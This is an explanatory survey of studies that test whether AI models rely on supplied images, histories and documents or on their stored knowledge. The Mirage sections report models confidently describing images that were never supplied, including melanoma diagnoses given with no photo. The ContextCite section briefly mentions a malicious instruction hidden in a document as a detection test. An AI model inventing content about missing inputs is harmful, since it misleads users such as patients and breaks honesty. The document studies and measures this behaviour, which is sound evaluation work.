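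In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all three versions on shopping histories from a video platform with a built-in shop. For each of 500 shopping sessions, a language model received the shopper's search query and compared the product she bought with others she had looked at, one pair at a time. It had to pick the product she bought from each pair, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

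| History supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Another shopper's | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| None | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |

Without any history, the models had only the query, the products and their general knowledge of what people buy, but they still achieved most of their advantage over guessing. Adding the shopper's own history gained them another 10 to 12 points. Another shopper's history, equally long and in the same format, helped none of the models, so the gain came from something specific to her rather than from the longer prompt or from seeing what anyone on the platform tends to buy.

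Such a test also needs a check for ordinary variation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce two different answers. Someone who runs each version once may mistake that variation for an effect of the missing input.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a question refers to an image that wasn't supplied, leading models often don't say that it is missing. This makes the no-input run harder to interpret for images than it ought to be. The Stanford University team wrote a set of 200 questions, called Phantom-0, that each refer to an image, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, and sent them with no image attached. One example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

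A *mirage* is a model's confident description of an image or other input that it never received. GPT-5 flagged answers that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of answers it didn't flag.

The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. Adding a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Mirages were rarer in the companies' own chat apps, but returned when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. All these models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates show that mirages can happen but don't measure how common they are now.

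When the input was missing, different models described different things. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked to name a celestial object, one model described Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. A person who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

Asking a model the same question many times without the input also gives a direct estimate of its prior. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Normal results and refusals were common, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma.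 Some tilt towards disease may still be reasonable, since people who ask about a mole often have a reason to worry.

### How much of a test score survives

The same team removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the *mirage score*. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

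These ratios overstate the problem, because models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%. Guessing inflates the ratio more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with yes-or-no questions, where a model that scored 75% with images could keep two thirds of that accuracy by answering at random.

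The published counts of correct answers without images also imply that, on three of the benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro's score without images was only 47%, 49% and 55% of its score with them. On the first two, the images therefore more than doubled the score, although Asadi and colleagues write that this never happened. The counts may come from a separate run. Still, 43.8% on a five-option test without its pictures is far above the 20% expected by chance, so the text of many questions does reveal the answer.

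To see how far such clues could go, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest public benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading image-reading model. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though they had not practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The result shows that a high score on this benchmark can't by itself establish that a model read the X-ray, but it doesn't show that the text-only model knows anything about a patient's lungs.

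### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers have long known that models can answer some image questions without the image. To find these questions, they usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess, then discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image and leaving the prompt unchanged. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

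That is a serious problem for the usual check. If a model can answer a question without the image, but only when the prompt doesn't say the image is missing, the check will classify the question as needing the image and keep it. The prompt in the real evaluation doesn't mention a missing image, so the model can answer correctly without using the image. MMMU-Pro shows how much filtering can miss. It excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models still answered 45 to 50% of its questions correctly without images.

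Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also exploits patterns too subtle for people to spot when it behaves as though an image were present. They acknowledge that they inferred this without examining the model's internals. A simpler explanation is possible, because the guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, and small changes in instructions can affect accuracy. Either way, a tester should remove the image and change nothing else.

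### Cleaning a benchmark

B-Clean, the procedure that the Stanford team proposes, applies this to existing benchmarks:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that appears on any of the lists.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever else it can answer.
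4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with their images.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
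| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The share of questions B-Clean removes overstates how many leak. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would discard about half of a sound benchmark. It discarded 77% of MicroVQA, well above what guessing alone would explain.

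All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that always repeated the answer it gave without the image would score about zero. On MMMU-Pro the models scored 67 to 73% on such questions, which is strong evidence that they used the images. On MicroVQA they did about as well as random choice. The models may have gained little from the images on those questions, or the questions may be the hardest in the set.

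Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and even those comparisons can be fragile. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks, but the new gaps are about 5 questions on one and 10 on the other.

### Models that fail without the image

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) did the same kind of removal and got a very different result. They collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three were based on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the hardest was based on the image alone. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

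Eleven models answered with the images: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini, two sizes of Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5-8B, two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Llama-3.2 11B Vision and Phi-4 Multimodal. All of them did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 from 49.8% to 10.0%.

The researchers then withheld the images from the six smaller open models, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. Even on the original questions, their accuracy fell from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without them.

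The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Stanford benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so a blind model can score by luck or by picking up clues in the options. Luck can't have helped much in the later study, where scores of 1 to 9% were lower than guessing among a few options would give. A model that replies that it sees no image and one that confidently describes the wrong thing are also both marked wrong, so a model could have a high mirage rate and still collapse on this benchmark. The models differ too, since Singla and colleagues didn't run the no-image test on Claude, Gemini or GPT.

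Singla and colleagues' own removal test casts doubt on their interpretation that scores fall from easy to hard questions because models rely on the text of the question. If the small models could answer only 5 to 9% of the original questions without the images, text alone can't account for scores of 40 to 69%. The new questions may just be harder, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers that Gemini had supplied for the hardest version. A model might still rely on its prior in a subtler way, by using the image to recognise the type of scene and then filling in the details from its prior, which removing the whole image can't detect.

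### How much a history adds

Tests of recommenders usually remove the user's history. The main task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark was to rank all the products a shopper had viewed, about 14 on average, with the one she bought at the top. Random ranking would succeed about 7% of the time. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with UniSAR, a conventional recommender trained on the platform's data. Each ranked the products once from the shopper's early, vague query (such as "campus ootd", where "ootd" means "outfit of the day") and once from her later, more specific one.

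| | Vague query, no history | Vague query, with history | Specific query, no history | Specific query, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |

On vague queries, GPT-5.2 and UniSAR score almost the same, but GPT-5.2 gets nearly all of its score from the query, the products and its stored knowledge, while UniSAR gets almost half from the history. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 25.4% with the history, so there is little sign that newer language models rank these products better.

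The history adds 1.8 points here and added 12 points for GPT-5.2 in the pairwise test. Both results can be right, because the history can raise the purchase's rank, often without putting it first. If the pairwise choices formed a ranking of 14 products, the purchase would move from an average place of about 4.8 without the history to 3.2 with it. Ranking the purchase first may not always be possible, since two people who tried the task on 100 sessions got it right only 34% of the time, against 25% for GPT-5.2.

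### Removing part of a signal

A history contains several kinds of information, and a finer test can separate them. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DuoLM*, built a recommender that predicts how many stars a reader will give a book, using up to ten books she has already rated. Without changing the trained model, they deleted the past ratings from its input in one test and shuffled them in another. Shuffling kept the same books and stars but attached the stars to the wrong books.

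Error was measured by negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns a low probability to the rating the reader actually chose. One version of the model had an error of 0.9249 with the ratings unchanged. Deleting the ratings raised the error by 0.1073 to 1.0322, close to the 1.0401 that results from predicting the same overall spread of ratings for everybody. Shuffling them raised it by only 0.0028. Shuffling changes nothing when a reader has only one past rating or gave every book the same number of stars, but it altered about half of the inputs.

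So the model relied on the ratings, but mostly to estimate how generously this reader rates. Which books she had liked made very little difference to the predictions. Her generosity is a signal about her, and it makes the predictions more accurate. But a reader who sees "4.6 stars for you" will probably assume the number reflects her taste in books, when it may mostly reflect that she gives nearly everything five stars.

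### When the wrong input is worse than none

Replacing a user's data with another user's keeps the format intact, so in some ways it is a fairer comparison than deletion. But the other user's data can make the output worse than no data would, and the test then exaggerates how much the user's own data contributed.

Kavuru, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *REPREC*, gave a language model a shopper's recent purchases as text, together with a compressed numerical summary of her behaviour from a conventional recommender. When they replaced the summary with another user's but kept the text, the hit rate (the share of cases in which her next item appeared in the top ten) fell by 11 to 30% across five product categories. A version trained with the same generic summary for every user beat the swapped version in all five. For sports products, the swap cut the hit rate by 30%, while the generic summary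 cut it by only 10%. Much of the drop from swapping therefore came from giving the model a summary that contradicted the text.

In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, Chen and Li (2026) found the same pattern with evidence about other people. Six small language models ranked eight films, products, videos or musical artists for each of 3,426 users. Some prompts included how many of 64 similar users had chosen each item. In a control, the counts came from 64 randomly chosen users who were about equally active. The score, NDCG@5, is 1 when the item the user later chose is ranked first, falls as that item moves down the list, and is 0 when it is below fifth place.

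| Test | Someone else's information | None, or generic | The right information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2, pairs correct | 68.1% | 70.8% | 83.1% |
| Kavuru and colleagues, sports products, top-ten hit rate | 0.284 | 0.366 | 0.407 |
| Chen and Li, NDCG@5 | 0.423 | 0.456 | 0.523 |

In all three tests, the wrong information did worse than no information. An auditor who reports only the gap between the right and wrong information would put the value of similar users' choices at 0.100 in the last row, although adding them to the history raised the score by only 0.067. The models responded to the counts, but also to random people's choices.

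### Test data that the model has already seen

Removal tests work only if taking away the input also takes away the information, which it doesn't if the model memorised the test data during training. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million film ratings. In that work, GPT-4o reproduced 80.76% of the dataset's film entries, and Llama-3.3 70B reproduced 7.65%. Models that had memorised more also recommended better on the dataset. This correlation doesn't prove that memorisation caused the better scores, since a stronger model may be better at both memorising and recommending.

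A list of films also contains much less information than a record of who liked them. The earlier work recovered only about 6% of the rating records from the smaller Llama models. Colacicco and colleagues could also separate real titles from invented ones with over 90% accuracy by examining a small model's internal activity, but they caution that this may only show that the model recognises real films.

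Memorisation can distort removal and swap tests in either direction. If the model has memorised which films are in the dataset, it may do well without a user's history, and the history will seem to add little. If it has memorised some users' ratings, a user's real history could lead it to reproduce the rest of her record, while somebody else's history would not. The swap test would then show a large effect specific to her that came from memorisation. This is less of a concern for the shopping sessions, which come from a company's private logs.

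Training a language model to recommend can create another kind of memorisation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* that such models rely heavily on pairs of items that appeared consecutively in the training data. If earlier customers bought a football and then a shirt, the model recommends the shirt to the next person who buys the football. The language model did this more than TIGER, a recommender that doesn't start from a pretrained language model. In five of six comparisons, the language model's relative advantage over TIGER was larger for users whose next purchase was covered by such pairs.

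Such a system would easily pass a swap test because a different history leads to different pairs, even though its recommendations assume that each user will do what earlier buyers did next.

### What a changed or unchanged output means

An unchanged output doesn't prove that a model ignored its input. If a model reports a normal chest X-ray both with and without the image, it may have ignored the scan, or it may have read a normal scan correctly. Asadi and colleagues propose that medical systems automatically compare the two answers before giving a result. They report that a heart-imaging system using such comparisons, among other checks, eliminated mirages without losing diagnostic accuracy. But simply treating matching answers as a warning would flag many healthy patients. Swapping in a scan with a known abnormality is more informative, because a model that still reports a normal result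 has either ignored the scan or misread it.

A missing input is itself unusual. UniSAR was trained on shoppers with histories, so its 14.1% without one may partly reflect an unfamiliar situation. With language models, a sentence or two of instruction in the prompt determined whether the same missing image led to a confident description, a cautious guess or a statement that there was no image, so there is no single "output without the image" to compare with.

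A changed output doesn't necessarily mean the model used the input correctly. In Chen and Li's control, random neighbours changed the rankings and made them worse. To test whether the models could read the evidence, Chen and Li also put the counts in the prompt and asked which item had the most support. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 71%. When comparing two items, Qwen3-4B chose the first one 95% of the time, which reflects an assumption about position unrelated to the counts.

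Chen and Li examined whether these reading tests could tell a designer when to trust the model with the evidence. For each request, their program chose whether to give the model only the history, add the similar users' choices as text, or combine the model's scores with a conventional recommender's. Adding the test results changed the program's decision in 23% of cases. It improved the ranking in 4.3% of all cases and worsened it in 4.8%, and the average score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.0019. Choosing one method in advance for each model and type of item, and using it for all users, worked better than deciding case by case.

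## Measuring whether an answer follows the supplied text or stored knowledge

A model may take its answer from a document even if it would give the same answer without it, as with the report on the normal chest X-ray. A *conflict test* avoids this ambiguity by using a document that contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If the model answers "Tagalog" when given an article in which Austrians speak Tagalog, the answer came from the article.

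### Contradicting what a model knows

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether six models followed a supplied document or their stored knowledge. It used more than 1,200 questions with short factual answers about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from stored knowledge alone, then again with a relevant document that was either intact or had its answer altered. The researchers multiplied doses and other quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They altered names to three different degrees, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

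The test needs intact documents as well as false ones, because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly if all of them were false. The table covers the cases where only the document or only the model's stored knowledge was right.

| Model | Document wrong: model follows it | Document wrong: model keeps its own right answer | Document right: model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
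| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The paper also reports a "context bias" for each model, which is only 30.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are half of those in the first column, apparently because they are percentages of both kinds of conflict combined. A model that always copied the document would score 50% on the paper's overall accuracy measure. Llama-3 scored 50.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.9%.

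Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. They also kept their own answer more often when they had given it a high probability. Each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both patterns resemble weighing evidence against a prior, although GPT-4o clearly gave the documents too much weight. Wu and colleagues tried a simple correction that keeps the model's original answer if its confidence ranks higher among the answers given without a document than the new answer's confidence ranks among those given with one. With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept its own wrong answer in 8.5% of conflicts, up from 2.1%.

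The newest comparable results, from November 2026, are in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026). It used 3,629 questions about dated events, each with one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one that left the question open. One prompt let the models use both the passage and their stored knowledge and told them to give the answer they believed. Another told them to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline. The table shows how often five of the six models gave the planted answer.

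| Model | Events before the model's training data ended | The same events, with the instruction to check | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |

High rates are expected for later events, because the models knew almost nothing that the passage could contradict. The rates for earlier events also include some questions that the models couldn't answer alone. GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 of 1,825 correctly without a passage. It gave up between 26% and 55% of those correct answers, depending on how often it adopted the planted answer on the other 403 questions. GPT-4o gave up 61% of its correct answers in ClashEval, which used different questions and a different prompt.

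An instruction to check the passage but give it priority made every model more likely to adopt false answers about events it could have known, probably because of the priority given to the passage. On 902 of the later questions, Lai and Huang tested the priority instruction alone and found that it raised the adoption of false answers, while adding the check brought the rate back down. The combined instruction also made models decline to answer from true passages, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on those fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the lost answers on earlier events. How much a model relies on context therefore depends partly on the prompt. For example, o4-mini was the hardest of the five models to mislead under one prompt and the second easiest under the other.

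Both benchmarks contain far more errors than a search engine would normally return, so their rates don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people. The contradictions are also artificial because most of the false passages in FutureBench are fluent accounts that a model wrote to support one wrong answer, with no competing page beside them. When Wu and colleagues supplied four more documents with each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the wrong one less often, though their overall accuracy fell. Conflict tests only cover cases where the supplied text and the model's stored knowledge disagree. When the two give the same answer, researchers need other methods, such as the probes Boer and colleagues used to attribute 87.1% of such answers to the supplied text.

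### How far a context moves the answer

Conflict tests usually count changed answers and so miss smaller shifts in probability. Du and colleagues define two scores that include them. The *persuasion score* of a context $c$, for a question $q$ about a particular person or thing, is

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the context leaves the probabilities where they were.

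The *susceptibility score* belongs to the person or thing in the question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)=H(A\mid q)-H(A\mid C,q).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so susceptibility is the average amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. This is the *mutual information* between context and answer.

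Suppose the model can answer only "friends" or "enemies", and is equally likely to get a sentence saying that the pair hugged or one saying that they quarrelled. The probabilities here are invented.

| | "Friends" after the hug | "Friends" after the quarrel | Average | Persuasion of the hug | Persuasion of the quarrel | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susie and Alia | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
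| Harry and Voldemort | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

For Susie and Alia, the hug's score is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.529-0.161=0.368$ nats. With two answers, the susceptibility can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The model's answer about Susie and Alia depends heavily on which sentence it received, while its answer about Harry and Voldemort hardly does.

The comparison point $p(a\mid q)$ is the average over contexts, which can differ from the model's answer with no context. If the model put 0.7 on Susie and Alia being friends when given no sentence, measuring from that value would give the hug sentence a score of 0.116. If every context changed the model's no-context answer to the same new answer, both of Du and colleagues' scores would be zero. An auditor who wants to know what a document added should measure from the no-context answer and report doing so.

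Du and colleagues calculated the scores for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 topics such as capitals and official languages. For open-ended questions, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than those that didn't on at least 95% of topics. The evidence for their hypothesis about famous names was weaker. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open-ended questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. How often a name appeared near its answer in the training data correlated only weakly with susceptibility, at −0.23.

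A high persuasion score doesn't mean the model followed the context, because the formula measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Nguyen and colleagues fix this by choosing a target answer and measuring how much closer the context moves the model to it. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability. If the target is "friends" and its probability starts at 0.7, the hug scores +0.2 and the quarrel −0.6. They also have a version for ratings, which counts a move from one star to four as most of the way to a target of five.

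Neither kind of score shows which source is correct. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a benchmark that varies whether the context is right, wrong, missing or mixed while keeping the question fixed. The divergence between the context and the model's stored knowledge rose when the context was wrong, but it was the same whether or not the model's own answer was right.

### Finding the sentences responsible

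A long document needs a finer test, because usually only a few of its sentences matter. In 2024, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that finds them by many small removals:

1. Split the context into $d$ parts, normally sentences.
2. Drop a random selection of them. A list $v$ records which sentences stay (1) and which go (0), with an even chance for each.
3. Give the model the shortened context and record the probability $f(v)$ that it would produce the original answer, word for word.
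4. Convert the probability to log-odds, $g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which suits a linear model badly, whereas log-odds have no limits.
5. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times, and find the weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ that minimise
$$\sum_{v}\Big(g(v)-b-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_iv_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$
6. Read off the weights. Each $w_i$ estimates how much sentence $i$ raises the log-odds of the answer.

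The term with $\lambda$ sets most weights to exactly zero, so 32 runs can suffice for a document of 98 sentences. Using it assumes that few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked. They called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability at least twofold. In news summaries, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences, and in answers to questions, 95% had at most 6.

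In the example with 98 sentences, Llama-3-8B used a Wikipedia article on Antarctica's climate to answer a question about the weather in January. Two sentences, about the Antarctic Peninsula and McMurdo Station, had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The model said that January temperatures at McMurdo range from −26 °C to −3 °C, but the article gives −26 °C as the average for August and −3 °C as the average for January. So the model took its figures from the text but misread them, and a reader can use the weights to find the sentence it misread.

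To test the weights, the researchers removed new random sets of sentences and predicted each removal's effect by adding up the weights of the sentences that remained. The predictions ranked the removals well by their actual effect. The researchers also removed the one, three or five top-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Across three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and reading the model's *attention*, the internal weights it uses to combine words. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document, ContextCite ranked it the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

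These measurements take computing time. In *Tokengeist* (2026), each use of ContextCite took 64 passes through the model, while attention-based scores took one.

Random removal works better than removing one sentence at a time when a document repeats a fact. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer's probability is 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if both are gone. Removing only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Random removal sometimes drops both, and a linear fit without the penalty then gives each a weight of about 2.2. But if the second copy is in the model's weights, removing text from the document can't delete it, and the sentence scores near zero however well it supports the answer.

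Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained copies of three open models on some of the material that would later appear in the context. They then compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the same passages for each original and its copy. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already known, but none could do so reliably. A low attribution score may therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it because it already knew the content.

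The footnotes in a chatbot's answer are usually a different kind of attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source *contributive* if it caused the model to write a statement, and *corroborative* if it supports the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then use another model to find sources that match. Such a citation can be accurate and let a reader check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the source influenced the answer.

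Outsiders also can't always use ContextCite, because it needs the probability of the answer, which some commercial services don't provide. Running the test on an open model instead is a poor substitute. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed sentences from passages accompanying yes-or-no questions and compared the effects across pairs of models. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

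### How much of a long answer matches the text

Conflict tests suit questions with one short answer. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024) examines longer answers. The researchers gave nine models up to 50 facts from a Wikipedia article, with the prompt "With this information, tell me about" followed by the topic. They split each answer into single facts and used a separate program to judge whether the context implied each one. In one example, the context described the Boeing 717 as a twin-engine jet airliner. GPT-4o repeated this and added that the plane can seat up to 117 passengers, which counted as stored knowledge. With longer contexts, about 70% of the facts in an average answer came from the context by this measure.

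The same team developed this into CoPE, short for Context and Parametric Evaluation. For an answer of $n$ single facts, the contextual knowledge score is

$$\text{CK}=100\times\frac{\text{number of facts that the context implies}}{n},$$

and everything else counts as stored knowledge. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, applied it to six models in English, Spanish and Danish. In English most scores levelled off at around 70 to 75. The two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55, perhaps because their longer, step-by-step answers drifted from the text. The prompt didn't forbid outside knowledge, so a score of 70 isn't a failure to follow instructions.

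CoPE measures matching, so like a corroborative citation, it can't show that a model took a fact from the supplied text. The team chose Wikipedia partly because models had probably trained on it, and a model could produce many of the "contextual" facts from memory. A smaller experiment on 20 topics deals with this by swapping names and places to make every sentence in the context false, so a model could hardly have produced the matching facts from memory.

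| Model | Score with true context | Score with false context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 55.3 | 52.9 |

The scores fell by only 2 to 11 points, which is good evidence that most of the matching facts came from the text. This is also a little worrying because the text was false.

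Models drew most on the first quarter of the context and least on the last, and shuffling the sentences changed this by only about 5%. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found a similar preference for earlier evidence in all seven models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory statements had more influence at the beginning or end of a context than in the middle. In both cases, a fact's position affects whether the answer reflects it, even though position isn't evidence about the topic.

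The remaining 25 to 50% of an answer is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the "stored knowledge" category can include memorised facts, generalisations and new inferences. The 117 seats might be a memorised fact about the Boeing 717 or a guess based on similar planes, and the score is the same either way. A low context score shows that the answer drew on something other than the document, but it doesn't identify the assumption behind it.

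### Highlighting the words that mattered

Some tools highlight the words in a document that supposedly influenced a model's answer. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses conflicting passages to test these highlights in cases where the source of the answer is known. For example, Newport County is a football club based in Newport, but one passage placed its headquarters in Ankara and another in Calgary. The answer therefore showed which passage, if either, the model had followed.

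The study tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Feature ablation* blanks out one word at a time. *Integrated gradients* add up how sensitive the answer is to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to real. A third method displays the model's attention. The fourth, MechLight, finds the single attention component that pushes the model most strongly towards its chosen answer over the rival, and displays only that component.

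The researchers then tried to predict from the five strongest highlights whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, feature ablation typically removed only about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight about 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9%. With two conflicting passages, MechLight removed only about 25% of the uncertainty over which one the model had used.

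MechLight's results probably overstate how well it works. It looks for a different component depending on whether the model gave the passage's answer or its own, so the highlights depend on the fact they are supposed to reveal. Someone who knows both candidate answers can see which one the model gave without the highlights.

Highlights were more useful for locating the answer within the text. Sun and colleagues scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the correct word always received the strongest highlight and 0.5 means it always ranked second. With two passages, MechLight averaged 0.526, integrated gradients 0.436 and attention 0.162. All four methods got worse on long passages. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one and the other two methods the earlier one, so a highlight may partly reflect an assumption about position built into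 the method.

### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose a film service records how many children's films each viewer finished last month (A) and a "family score" (B). B happens to equal A for every viewer. The average viewer has 1 for both, and one viewer has 3 for both. The service's model gives this viewer's film a score of 6, compared with 2 for the average viewer. How much of the 4-point difference is due to A, and how much to B?

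A popular way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the expected score when it is revealed. This requires an assumption about the inputs that are still hidden. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two choices. The *interventional* version fills in a hidden input from the whole population, ignoring what is already known about the viewer. The *observational* version fills it in from people who share the viewer's known values, so if A is 3, it takes B to be 3 as well.

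In a linear model, the interventional credit for input $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. Three models that the service might be using give:

| Model's formula | Her score | Interventional credit (A, B) | Observational credit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 6 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2B | 6 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A + B | 6 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The observational values of 2 and 2 for the first model come from averaging the two orders. If A comes first, it gets all 4 points and B gets none. If B comes first, it gets all 4 points because knowing B reveals A, even though the formula never uses B.

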